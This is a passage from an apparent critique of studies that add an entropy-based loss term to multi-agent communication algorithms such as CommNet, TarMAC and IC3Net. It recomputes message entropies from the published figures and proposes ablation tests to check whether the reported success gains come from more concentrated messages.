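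The effects on training speed are less consistent. With the new loss, TarMAC needed 1,020 more epochs to converge in the October paper and 820 more in the November paper, but it converged slightly sooner in the June paper. CommNet converged sooner in both 2025 papers but later in the June paper.

In November, Zhang and colleagues also reported a Topology Efficiency Index, the success rate divided by the number of messages. It improved for all five algorithms, by 3% for GA-Comm and up to 53% for CommNet. Dividing out the change in success rate shows that the CommNet agents sent about 10% fewer messages and the others at most 3% fewer. The rest of the improvement came from higher success rates.

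The November paper gives enough data to estimate component entropies for CommNet and IC3Net too. IEI fell by 36% for CommNet and 19% for IC3Net. After allowing for the higher success rates, component entropy fell from about 5.4 to 4.8 bits for CommNet and from about 4.4 to 4.1 bits for IC3Net. The messages became somewhat more concentrated when both terms were in the loss, but much less than the fall in the index suggests.

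### Taking the success rate back out

The same calculation is possible for all five algorithms in the June paper, because Zhang and colleagues report the final values of IEI and success. Multiplying the two gives H.

| Algorithm | IEI × success without the term | H, bits | IEI × success with the term | H, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 7.5 × 0.74 | 5.55 | 5.5 × 0.90 | 4.95 |
| MAGIC | 6.71 × 0.893 | 5.99 | 5.59 × 0.999 | 5.58 |
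| GA-Comm | 5.21 × 0.94 | 4.90 | 5.21 × 0.94 | 4.90 |
| IC3Net | 5.67 × 0.85 | 4.82 | 5.21 × 0.98 | 5.11 |
| TarMAC | 7.71 × 0.76 | 5.86 | 6.86 × 0.96 | 6.59 |

These are products of rounded end values, which may come from different epochs, so small differences mean little. IEI fell for every algorithm except GA-Comm, where it stayed level. Component entropy fell for CommNet and MAGIC, stayed level for GA-Comm, and rose for IC3Net and TarMAC. TarMAC's rise, to 6.59 bits, is the largest change in the table. A vector of 128 independent random draws from a bell curve would have about the same entropy, so a loss designed to concentrate messages appears to have left them almost as spread out as random noise.

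CommNet's fall may not be real either. If Zhang and colleagues averaged IEI over their three runs, one run with a low success rate would inflate the average, because IEI divides entropy by success rate. Suppose component entropy was exactly 5 bits in every CommNet run, and success rates were 92%, 92% and 41% without the term and 98%, 98% and 79% with it. These rates match the reported averages and spreads. The average IEI would then fall from 7.7 to 5.5, close to the reported fall from 7.5 to 5.5. The real runs may have looked different, but the published figures are consistent with unchanged entropy.

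### Why success might have risen

Zhang and colleagues offer two reasons for the gains. The first is that penalising spread-out messages leaves the agents fewer codes to search through, so they find a good one sooner. For this they cite IMAC, which penalises a different quantity, mutual information. The second is that concentrated messages should focus backpropagation's error signals on the components that matter, making learning less noisy.

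Neither reason fits the recomputed entropies very well, though both are plausible. They require messages to become more concentrated, but TarMAC, which had the only clear gain in success, seems to have made them less concentrated. The final values can't rule out that concentration helped during training and then faded. Publishing H and S separately for every epoch and run would settle this without new experiments.

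The unmodified algorithms may also have been undertrained, in which case many kinds of change would have helped. Their success rates are low compared with earlier work. Singh and colleagues got 93% from CommNet on the easy level with blind cars, against 75% here with cars that can see. On the same level, *TarMAC* (2018) reports nearly 100% for both CommNet and TarMAC, and *Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network* (2019), which introduced GA-Comm, reports 99.7% for GA-Comm and 93.5% for CommNet. One difference is that Singh and colleagues started with light traffic and raised the arrival probability from 0.1 to 0.3 between epochs 250 and 1,250, while Zhang and colleagues list a single value of 0.3. If the gains disappear when the baselines get the same gradual start, the new term was compensating for a hard training schedule.

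The term might also help the cars drive without affecting what they communicate. In IC3Net, the message is the agent's internal state, and the agent chooses its action from that same state. Any pressure on the message therefore also changes the state behind driving decisions, as many ordinary penalties on a network's activity would. To test this, researchers could block the channel during training and compare agents with and without the term. The code published with *Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Communication and Teaming* (Niu, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021), which introduced MAGIC, has a setting that blocks the channel for MAGIC and for versions of the other four algorithms. If the term improves blocked agents as much as communicating ones, the gain does not come from messages. The same runs would show how well cars that can see one cell around them drive without communicating.

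If the gain does depend on messages, two more variants would show whether concentration is the cause. One reverses the sign of the term, so that training rewards spread-out vectors at the same strength. If this works just as well, compactness isn't the reason for the gain. The other computes component entropy after multiplying the message by a fixed Hadamard matrix, so that training rewards concentration in coordinates that have no special role in the network.

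The simplest test of whether the trained messages are usefully compact is to set all but the largest 32 components of each message to zero and see if the cars still avoid each other. Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on random components of the receiver's combined embedding. Their redundancy penalty can also detect two components that always carry the same value, which component entropy can't do because it is computed from one message at a time. The rounding and counting that Yu and colleagues used would give an upper bound on the message entropy itself.

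All of these tests would be more informative on the medium and hard levels. On the easy level, MAGIC and IC3Net with the new term already succeed in nearly every episode, so a better method could not stand out.
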